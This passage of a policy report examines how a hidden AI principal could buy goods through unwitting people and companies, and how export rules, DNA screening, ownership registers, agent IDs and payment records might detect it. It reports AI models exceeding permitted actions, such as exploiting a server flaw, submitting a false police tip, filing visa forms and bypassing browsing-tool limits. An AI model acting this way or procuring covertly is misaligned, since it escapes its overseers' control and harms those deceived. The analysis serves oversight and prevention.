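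Low demand for workers is not much of an obstacle to a hidden principal and may even help, because a client with one errand and dozens of applicants can be choosy. An AI agent also does not need a special marketplace, since Luna found its staff on Indeed and its decorators on Yelp. The kind of work matters more. People on RentAHuman have carried signs, delivered drinks and walked in circles, but nobody is known to have used the site to obtain controlled goods or have anything difficult made.

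## Know-your-customer rules when the buyer may be an AI

A worker on RentAHuman has no duty to find out who the client is or what the job is for, but banks, company registries and sellers of some goods must make similar checks. Legislators wrote most of these know-your-customer rules before software could place an order by itself. The checks would therefore detect an AI buyer only if it looked suspicious by the standards that apply to people.

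### What an exporter has to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls on dual-use goods. Exporters must work out for themselves whether a shipment needs a licence. For goods on the control list, this depends largely on the product and its destination. Catch-all controls also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they will be used for a prohibited purpose.

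The legal definition of knowing about a circumstance, which Export Law Blog reproduces, covers certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. NYU Compliance and Enforcement, a law school's blog, describes such awareness as an equal alternative to actual knowledge. In the corkscrew example, the owner of the machine shop would legally know about the unlicensed copies if she were wilfully blind to them, but not if the customer had deceived her well.

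BIS's proposed rule *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" in the definition of knowledge and added a reasonable-person standard. An honest but careless exporter could then have been liable for missing what a reasonable one would have noticed. The older wording stayed in place.

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance that dates from 1996, explains how exporters should apply the test. They should first look for red flags in the information that reaches them. If they find none, they can generally rely on what the customer tells them and have "no affirmative duty" to verify it. If they find one, they must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers don't explain the red flag, they should drop the sale or give BIS the facts and wait.

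Exporters may not escape this duty by keeping themselves ignorant, for example by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing what a product is for. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. Managers at the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts took a milder approach and never asked what the parts were for. An American exporter could lawfully do the same until a red flag appeared. Delivery of the parts to a firm other than the one that ordered them would arguably have been a red flag.

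In discussing charges against a company called Amplifier Research, Export Law Blog also pointed out that the definition of knowledge leaves unclear when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. BIS advises that what one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge, but its guidance does not cover a firm that lets an AI agent handle its orders. If the agent's records showed that a customer had been evasive and no employee read them, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew. BIS could reasonably regard leaving the records unread as another kind of self-blinding.

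### Red flags and software

The guidance lists 29 red flags, and none concerns whether a human placed the order. Several would still apply to an AI buyer. An AI system that had just set up a company would have little or no business background, and it might be reluctant to explain what the goods were for. Its order might also be a poor fit for its supposed business, as in BIS's example of a small bakery that wants several sophisticated lasers.

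Some other red flags would be less useful if the buyer were an AI. BIS warns exporters about customers who do not know how a product performs but still want it. That describes many traders who buy for someone else, but a language model could discuss the specifications fluently. A customer who turns down routine installation or training would still be suspicious, because an AI system with a hidden workshop would have as much reason as a person to keep the supplier's technicians out.

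Mistakes by honest AI agents could also make red flags less informative. Mona, the agent that ran the Stockholm café, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. A supplier who looked into that order would have found a real café and a software error. If sellers often see harmless mistakes like this, they will have less reason to investigate strange orders.

The rules govern exports, so whether or not an AI is involved, they have little bearing on a sale between two companies in the same country unless the seller knows that the goods will go abroad. Separate domestic rules cover some goods, such as radioactive material, but not most pumps and machine tools.

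### The servers that never left California

Prosecutions of people accused of smuggling AI chips show how these duties work against determined buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China, and Nvidia makes many of the chips at issue. The buyers in these cases were human. Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, no court has yet tested the allegations.

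In one case the sellers' checks succeeded. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, in 2023 three men began seeking servers from a California hardware company for buyers in China. One of them, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a company in Thailand. He signed a certification that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million toward the order.

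Before the seller's compliance review, English asked the company to add his two associates to the emails. The seller replied that one associate's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English tried to buy another 500 servers from the same seller in the name of a second Thai company, and failed again.

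This is good evidence for the safeguard claim. Neither company had to find out who really wanted the servers, because it was enough that nobody could confirm the supposed buyer. The seller became suspicious partly because English made a mistake with the emails, which a more careful buyer would have avoided. The manufacturer's check did not depend on that mistake, so it would probably be more reliable than the seller's against an AI system.

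The certificate achieved less because it relies on the signer's fear of punishment for lying. That fear might deter a hired stranger who doubted the statement, but it would not deter one who believed it.

### The replicas in the warehouse

Another case involved far more money. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment of three people, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer that press reports identify as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and a manager in the manufacturer's Taiwan office directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers that would go on to China. The third man, Ting-Wei Sun, was a broker.

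The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In a few weeks of spring 2025, at least $510 million worth went to China. False records named the company as the end user, which satisfied the manufacturer's internal approval process. In August 2025 the manufacturer audited a warehouse where the servers were supposed to be, but the defendants had allegedly filled it with non-working replicas. They used some of the replicas again when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas.

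Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The official account does not explain what first made investigators suspicious.

If the allegations are true, the manufacturer's compliance staff were unwitting intermediaries inside their own company. They made the kind of checks that know-your-customer rules are meant to ensure, including inspecting in person. But the people deceiving them included one of the company's founders, who knew how it approved sales. To copy this, an AI principal would have to recruit a senior insider, who would know much of what was going on. The case is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could rely on unwitting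 people alone.

A $2.5 billion purchase attracted an audit and an inspection, but the audit took place months after servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars had gone. This weakens Timothy B. Lee's argument that large undertakings are easier to notice.

### When the seller is in on it

A third case involves an apparent red flag, a company with a real estate name buying AI chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that four people bought Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal. They allegedly exported 400 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, and received more than $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 newer chips.

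Red flags help only if the seller wants to obey the law. FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the US attorney asked, "What in heaven's name, is a realty company from Tampa doing, sending GPUs" abroad. BIS wants exporters to ask almost exactly this question about the bakery and its lasers. It did not help here because Brian Raymond of Alabama, who allegedly supplied these chips, was one of the four defendants.

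The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) describes related schemes. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, using false shipping papers. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

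Prosecutors also charged a New York businessman, Fanyue Gong, whose associates allegedly obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. Some of the chips were supposedly for American customers, and they went first to American warehouses. The original sellers may therefore have seen only a domestic sale, for which export law required few checks. The department's account does not establish how much the straw purchasers knew, and it omits what started the investigation.

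Detection can take a long time. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian businessman, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes a prosecutor who accuses Lui of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. According to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026), Lui bought and sent the goods in 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came about two years after the last shipment.

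In four of these five cases, at least some of the goods allegedly reached China. That proportion is weak evidence of how well sellers' checks work in general, because orders that sellers refuse early seldom lead to a prosecution. The Californian order became public partly because the buyer had already signed documents and paid a deposit.

Banks could have noticed the more than $50 million that Hsu and his company received in transfers originating in China. The law firm Davis Polk explains that export law forbids banks to finance a transaction they know is a violation, and that authorities can treat a bank that disregards the facts as having known. BIS recommends that banks check their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of companies that have shipped certain sensitive goods to Russia. Those lists would not include a company that an AI system had set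 up a month earlier.

### Parent companies and rented computers

BIS publishes an Entity List of organisations to which it restricts exports. Until September 2025 the restrictions did not automatically cover companies owned by listed organisations. BIS then adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*. An exporter who knew that a customer had a listed owner had to find out the size of the owner's stake. If the exporter could not, it had to apply for any licence the owner's status might require.

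The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year in November 2025, in exchange for China suspending its own export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension leaves a gap in the controls on Chinese companies, but even in force the rule would do little about an AI buyer, because software owns no shares and no listed organisation has to have a stake in the company the AI uses.

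The ownership problem persists. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

A customer who leases a chip can use it without ever receiving it. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on physical shipments. The main change, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

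Data centres will therefore have to learn more about their customers. This could help with AI principals, since computing power is the one resource that an AI system can use without a person's physical help. But the licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a data centre could comply fully without learning whether a person or software directs the account.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

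Biologists can order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. The company can find out who the customer is and compare the sequence, mostly using software, with those of dangerous organisms. If the sequence matches one of these, the company's staff should ask where the customer works and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to send it.

Comparing ordered DNA sequences with a database of dangerous ones is a promising check against a hidden principal because the order itself contains evidence of its possible use. The Malaysian machinists could examine a centrifuge part without recognising it, but a DNA supplier with a good database can recognise part of a dangerous virus even if it believes everything the customer says. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. However, researchers have placed test orders that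 got through some suppliers' screening.

Most of the screening began voluntarily. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both sequences and customers. American law separately requires a licence to export genetic material from certain listed pathogens. But a supplier outside the consortium that never checked a domestic customer's sequence might break no rule, so what it knew would not matter legally.

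The US government has tried to use its research money to change this. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 told the office to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The government's AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers with strong screening and customer checks. A condition on grants doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a hidden principal would most likely be among them. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a bill from 2023, would have required suppliers themselves to screen.

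The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 for companies that make synthetic DNA, companies that sell machines for making it, and their customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a binding rule as part of its Biotech Act. It would require sellers to screen orders for products of concern and to check that the buyer has a legitimate need. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

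A customer check would obstruct an AI system that had no institution behind it. Suppliers expect anyone who orders a sensitive sequence to work for a university or company that studies such sequences, and they can call the institution to confirm this. The same check would probably not reveal an AI agent that placed orders for a real laboratory, as agents increasingly do. The supplier would find an institution with a legitimate reason to buy DNA, and would have to rely on the laboratory to notice an order that none of its scientists had wanted.

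Record-keeping can deter a buyer even if the seller would not refuse the order, as it presumably did when Aum Shinrikyo avoided the legitimate collections of organisms. It might also deter an AI system that expected someone to review its orders later.

### Who is behind the company?

Exporters and DNA suppliers mostly deal with companies, so their customer checks are only as good as their information about who owns and runs those companies. Many countries require companies to name their beneficial owners for this reason. In the United States, the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which JD Supra describes, has required banks to identify the people behind corporate customers since 2018. Under the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1010* (2024), a bank must identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it.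 A company with no large shareholder therefore still has to name a human being.

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the US Treasury. The duty began in January 2024, and the Treasury expected more than 30 million existing companies to report. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, and they do not have to name American owners.

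Narrowing the register hurt investigators more than sellers. The register was never public, so an exporter could not have used it to look up a new customer, but the police could have searched it for everyone behind a suspicious company. They now have to piece that information together from bank records and state registers, and many states do not ask who owns a company.

Britain, by contrast, has kept a public register since 2016 of the people who control companies, generally those with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. For years people could enter almost any name. In November 2025 the registrar, Companies House, began requiring new directors and controlling owners to prove their identity, and gave existing ones a year to do the same. Sellers anywhere can search the register for free.

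An identity check shows that a person exists and has agreed to appear on the register, but not that this person makes the decisions. If the Andon Labs shop had been in London, the register could have named the company's owners accurately without showing that Luna was running the shop. Nobody would have broken the rule, because directors may delegate their work to software, just as they may to a manager.

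The owners' names would still be useful. If Luna had started to order something dangerous, the police could have found its owners, who could have switched it off. Someone paid to lend their name to a company would be less help. Christina Chapman says she did not know that she was serving North Korea. But people in that position can at least tell investigators who recruited them and how the orders arrived.

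### A company with no human in control

These registers rest on the assumption that there is a human being to find. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that there might not be. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern argues that the agreement could commit the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. If the last member then left and the law allowed the company to continue, the software would in effect control a legal person, through which it could own property, make contracts and sue.

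In Bayern's argument, the company, not the AI system, would be the legal person. The software would only determine what the company did. Meir Dan-Cohen had imagined an ownerless corporation in 1986, and Bayern added the argument that existing statutes might already permit something similar.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took up the idea in 2018 and regarded it as a serious danger. He called such companies algorithmic entities. A court could fine one but not imprison it, and it would have no human manager whom the threat of prison might restrain. LoPucki also doubted that governments could easily ban them. American states and some small countries compete for company registration fees. A company can usually register in one place and do business in another, so if one state banned algorithmic entities, another might accept them.

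There are good legal objections. A model law that many American states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the regulation of AI, disagrees and doubts that courts would let a company exist without members when legislators plainly never intended it. No court is known to have decided the point. The argument is harder to make for other kinds of company. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director.

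Other objections are practical. A company needs a bank account, and an American bank that followed the Customer Due Diligence Rule would ask for the name of a human manager. A landlord or a large supplier might ask too. Someone would also have to set up the company and then give it away, and that person would know about the arrangement. A state could dissolve the company once it found out, and a court could freeze its assets.

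An AI system would probably not need an ownerless company. Luna and Mona worked through an ordinary company whose owners were happy to lend its name. An ownerless company would matter most to a system that had lost its human owners' cooperation or never had it, but such a system would also have the most trouble setting one up. LoPucki's argument about competition between jurisdictions holds up better than the rest of the case, because it applies equally to companies that have a human owner in name only.

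### What stricter checks would cost

BIS has deliberately kept its requirements light, promising in its guidance to keep the burden on exporters low. A duty to investigate every customer would fall hardest on small firms, which seldom have compliance staff. A large chip manufacturer can send someone to look for an end user in Thailand, but a machine shop with thirty workers would more likely turn the order down. The Affiliates Rule imposed a similar burden. According to the law firm Fenwick, it took effect immediately and caused difficulties for businesses that couldn't easily find out who owned their customers.

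Such refusals also affect honest buyers. "Little or no business background" describes most start-ups, and a biologist who works outside a university may struggle to prove to a DNA supplier that her research is legitimate. The November rule on AI chips added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because smugglers had moved goods through some countries to China. It exempts companies with American headquarters but not most local ones, which must now wait for a licence even when their orders are honest.

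Registers of beneficial owners can also compromise privacy. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that letting the general public see them interfered too much with the owners' private lives. Some people have good reasons to keep their names off a public list, such as a shopkeeper with a violent former husband. A closed register protects them better, but sellers cannot use it. As a compromise, a seller could ask a registrar to confirm a specific claim without seeing the whole record, much as a regulator can confirm a radioactive materials licence.

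Strict rules in one country can move purchases to another. UN Resolution 1540 obliges governments to maintain export controls but leaves enforcement to them. Smugglers have reason to route chips through Thailand only while that is easier than a direct sale. Similarly, a DNA supplier that screens its customers can lose business to a foreign one that does not. Checks are still useful when they displace a purchase, because the buyer has to find a new supplier, pay for longer shipping and perhaps go through another customs inspection, and each step gives someone another chance to notice something wrong.

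A rule aimed specifically at AI buyers would have to be narrow. If sellers treated every automated order as suspicious, they would have to question even a hospital's stock-control program. Requiring sellers to ask which person or company is responsible for an order would be less of a burden, and for most goods they could comply by adding one line to the order form. Buyers could still lie, but they would have to name someone, and technical schemes for identifying AI agents might later help sellers check whether an agent really acts for the person or company named.

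## Monitoring purchases that an AI directs

A seller can learn a name by asking who is responsible for an order, but the name is useful only if somebody notices that the order is odd. When an AI agent places the order, up to six parties hold part of the evidence: the AI model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, the payment network, any marketplace the agent uses, the seller, and the person hired for the physical work.

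### Six partial views of one order

Suppose an AI agent that manages an office building orders forty beehives for a roof with room for four. It pays by card and hires someone through an online marketplace to carry them upstairs.

| | What it sees | What it lacks | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The agent's messages, if it runs the model itself | The size of the roof, and whether the hives arrived | Serious incidents only, in a few places |
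| Deploying company | The agent's instructions, records and spending | Time to read everything | None specific to AI purchases |
| Payment network | Payer, seller, date and amount | Usually, what the money bought and why | Falls mainly on the banks |
| Marketplace | The job, the client's account and its other jobs | Purchases made elsewhere | Generally none |
| Seller | Forty hives and an address | The buyer's orders from other sellers | Only for certain goods |
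| Hired person | The boxes and the roof | Who is behind the job | Generally none |

The developer can read the agent's messages only if it runs the model on its own computers and has not promised the customer that it will delete what the agent writes. These messages are often the best evidence of what a purchase is for, because agents tend to write out their plans before acting. The few laws that require developers to report incidents concern deaths and catastrophes, so they would seldom cover an unusual purchase.

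American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the US Treasury. This rule might cover the purchase of the hives, but not the payment to the person who carries them, since the median job on RentAHuman paid $25.

A marketplace can have information about its clients that its workers lack. RentAHuman, for example, can tell which jobs arrived through a channel for software, but its workers cannot. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing workers which channel each job came through and warning them about risky kinds of job. This would take little work, since the site already has the information it needs. They also suggest that a person should approve any job above a set level of risk, judged by its price, its category and the number of workers requested.

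Sellers' duties depend on the goods. Under an EU regulation that has applied since 2021, sellers and online marketplaces must report within 24 hours any suspicious transaction involving certain chemicals that can be used in explosives. No similar duty applies to most machine tools.

In Britain it is an offence to withhold information that might prevent a terrorist act, and a jury convicted Ashton Evans of this after the Leyton fire. A person hired to carry boxes up a staircase has no such information. So the two parties who know the size of the roof, the deploying company and the hired person, have no duty to tell anyone about the order.

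### How quickly a developer notices

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* provided some evidence of how promptly a developer finds problems in its own records. It describes actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and the company's internal work. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. None of the published examples is a purchase, but submitting a false form is similar to placing a misleading order.

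The best-documented case is a false tip to the police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts or buy anything, but had not forbidden submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

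The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that only after Anthropic called did they find it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam. An ordinary filter at the receiving end had prevented any harm before Anthropic knew there was a problem. But the filter gave nobody a reason to contact Anthropic, so the company did not learn of the problem that way.

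Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, including a fourth incident from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious.

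The delay arose because nobody knew that these transcripts needed searching. The amount of text was evidently not the main obstacle, since the company searched several thousand times as much within weeks. A developer that looks only where it expects trouble could likewise miss a strange purchase.

These cases are imperfect evidence about monitoring purchases. Anthropic was reading its own tests, so customer privacy didn't limit what it could read. In that respect, its task was easier than that of a company monitoring its customers' agents. But Anthropic was reviewing old records. A system that checked each payment before it went through would have less time to assess it but could stop it.

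Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all of the described cases in the company's own trials. Those trials are weaker evidence of the tools' reliability because the company already knew what the tools had to catch. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

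Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, and that a White House task force then told AI companies that immediate disclosure of unauthorised behaviour was "not optional". The account comes from a small news site. If it is right, developers are under strong political pressure to report such incidents, but they could ignore that pressure more easily than a law with penalties.

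### Identifiers for agents

The false tip arrived with its name and contact fields empty, so even a detective who suspected software would have had trouble working out whom to call. To address this kind of problem, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it, as distinct from the model that thousands of people share. The ID would be similar to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one aircraft and leads to its maintenance history.

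An ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are accompanying information such as the name of the company running the system, its safety certificates, and any earlier incidents. If the beehive supplier received an ID with the order, it could find out which company was running the agent and ask it whether it wanted forty hives.

Existing labels identify individual agents poorly. A user account distinguishes between customers but not between agents belonging to the same customer. An access key for a hotel-booking service identifies the agent only to that service. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a similar limit for a digital fingerprint of the model itself. Agents that run on the same release share a fingerprint, so it can narrow the search to a group but not to one agent.

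IDs could also record how agents are related. When one agent starts several others and gives each a task, Chan and colleagues would link the new IDs to the original one, so an investigator who found one agent could trace the rest. This would help if a project consisted of many small orders, since each could be traced to the original agent.

A seller can rely on an agent's ID only if nobody altered it on the way, the claimed author issued it, and it belongs to the agent that presented it. Chan and colleagues think that existing technology, such as encrypted connections and digital signatures, can largely provide these assurances. The seller must also trust the author, which is a much less technical problem. If a newly formed company vouches for its own agent, for example, the seller still has to find out about the company.

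*Visibility into AI Agents*, published earlier the same year, had proposed identifiers that would link an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID would let someone stop a harmful agent without shutting down every copy of the model. It also warns that people could steal IDs or use them to single out an agent's user for attack. Because an ID could be stolen, it would give investigators a good lead but only weak evidence of guilt.

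### Tying the agent to a responsible person

An identifier shows which agent placed an order, but not whether anyone authorised it. Tobin South and colleagues address this problem in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) with a scheme that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

The scheme uses three digital credentials. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third, the delegation token, records what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long. A seller who receives them can check that they are genuine and that the order falls within the permission. If the building's owners had authorised the agent to buy cleaning products for up to £200 a month, the beehive supplier's software would reject the order because beehives are not cleaning products.

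Permissions of this kind would be most useful against an agent that had gone beyond its instructions. They also suggest a better way to write the instructions in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic had listed what the model must not do, and the list did not mention forms. A delegation token lists what the agent may do, so anything its author forgot is forbidden by default. But such a list is hard to write for an agent whose job is to explore.

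The scheme would be less effective against people who authorised a harmful purchase or lent their name to one. If Christina Chapman had signed a delegation token for North Korea's IT workers, the token would have been genuine, but investigators would have had her name from the start. A token also proves only that someone approved the agent, so the responsible person on record could still be a hired stranger who did not understand what he was approving.

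None of this was settled practice by late 2026. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described agent identities, instance identifiers and permission systems as early-stage, and said it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for comment on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. In October, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* was still working out formal definitions of what counts as an identifier. No known American law requires a seller to ask for an identifier.

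### Payment schemes for agents

Payment companies have moved faster, because they lose money when they cannot tell an authorised agent from a thief. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives each one a substitute card number, so the customer's bank can see that an agent made the payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced that October, lets an approved agent sign its messages to a shop, so the shop can tell it apart from other bots.

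Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, captures more detail about what the customer wanted in digitally signed records called mandates. If the customer is present, she approves specific goods at a specific price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs a description of what it may buy and on what conditions. In the case of the forty hives, the mandates would show whether she had asked for forty, for "some beehives", or for none at all.

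These schemes help settle who should pay for a mistake. Their designers were not trying to detect dangerous purchases, and an authorised payment can be for something harmful. But the signed record could help the police afterwards, because it preserves an instruction that might otherwise exist only in the agent's logs.

The schemes are also optional. Luna bought the San Francisco shop's stock with an ordinary company card, so a bank that looked at the shop's account would have seen a small retailer paying its suppliers.

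### One false alarm in 252

More information is useful only if someone can pick out the few orders that need attention. In the RentAHuman study, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect signs such as requests to create accounts, or many places at low pay. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings. The researchers judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless.

Only harmless postings can produce false alarms. If 51 of the 303 postings were abusive, 252 were harmless, and the false-alarm rate was 1 in 252, or about 0.4 per cent. The paper gets 0.3 per cent because it divides the one false alarm by all 303 postings.

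In the study, 98 per cent of the rules' alarms were correct, but most would be false if harmful orders were rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 orders are harmful. At the study's false-alarm rate of about 0.4 per cent, the other 99,990 orders would produce about 397 false alarms. Even if the rules caught all ten harmful orders, only 10 of 407 alarms, about 2.5 per cent, would be correct. The rules are equally accurate in both cases, but about one posting in six on RentAHuman was abusive, compared with one order in 10,000 in this example.

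The count of 51 is also doubtful because the paper's six classes of abuse contain only 35 postings. One rule, which flags jobs offering many places at low pay, supposedly caught 34 abusive postings, but at most 30 postings in the classes offered more than one place. Some of the 51 must therefore fall outside the classes.

The labels were not entirely independent of the rules either. The researchers labelled the postings first and then wrote the rules, which they say prevented circular reasoning. It did stop them from choosing most of the labels to suit the rules. But they wrote the rules knowing which postings they needed to catch, so good results on the same postings were to be expected. They also re-examined two borderline postings after the rules had flagged them, and decided that both were abusive. Small changes in these judgements have a large effect:

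| Postings counted as abusive | False alarms in the study | Rate | False alarms in 100,000 orders, 10 of them harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51, as the paper reports | 1 of 252 | 0.4% | 397 |
| 49, without the two borderline postings | 3 of 254 | 1.2% | 1,181 |
| 35, as in the six classes | 17 of 268 | 6.3% | 6,343 |

Even if all the labels are right, one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. With one mistake in 252, the usual 95 per cent range is about 0.01 to 2.2 per cent, or about 10 to 2,200 false alarms in the imaginary orders. The researchers also left obvious tests and spam out of their count of false alarms, but a reviewer at a real marketplace would have to deal with them. Finding the true rate requires testing the rules on new postings that the rule writers have not seen.

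A better way to reduce false alarms is to watch fewer orders. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 100,000 orders are for goods on a control list, and that these include all ten harmful orders. The same rules, applied only to those 1,000 orders, would raise about four false alarms instead of 397. This approach depends on having the right list, and the goods in the Malaysian centrifuge case were not on any list that applied in Malaysia.

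### Pooling reports from several sellers

When a buyer divides a project among several sellers, each seller sees only one piece, which may reveal as little as a single centrifuge part did. If the sellers reported their suspicions to a shared office, someone there could compare the reports and work out what the project was.

Banks already report suspicious transactions to one part of the US Treasury, which can compare the reports, and a 2001 law protects American banks from being sued when they share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorism. The EU's rule on chemicals for explosives similarly requires sellers to send reports to a national contact point. There is no equivalent for ordinary machine parts or for errands.

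Pooling could also reduce false alarms. If each seller wrongly flags one harmless order in 252, and the mistakes are independent, two sellers will both flag an honest customer only once in 63,504 cases. If 99,990 honest customers each placed one order with each seller, one or two of them would be flagged by both.

In practice the mistakes would not be independent. A new company with no website looks odd to every seller it approaches, so an honest start-up could collect several reports in a week. Waiting for two reports would also miss a harmful buyer whom only one seller had noticed. Pooled reports are more useful when they contain different kinds of evidence. For example, a seller's doubt about the quantity ordered and a courier's report of an empty building are more useful together than two sellers' doubts about the same web address.

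Agent identifiers would improve such a system, because it could match reports about the same agent even if they named different goods. They would also make its mistakes more serious. If the beehive supplier wrongly reported the building's agent, the window cleaner and the lift company might refuse its orders too. An office that collected reports would need a way for honest customers to find out about an error and correct it, without telling a suspect that the police were interested.

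### Privacy and cost

People often have good reasons to keep private the information that would explain a purchase. An agent's instructions might mention a medical condition, an unannounced product or a divorce. Searching customers' conversations therefore raises much greater privacy concerns than searching 481 million transcripts of a company's own tests.

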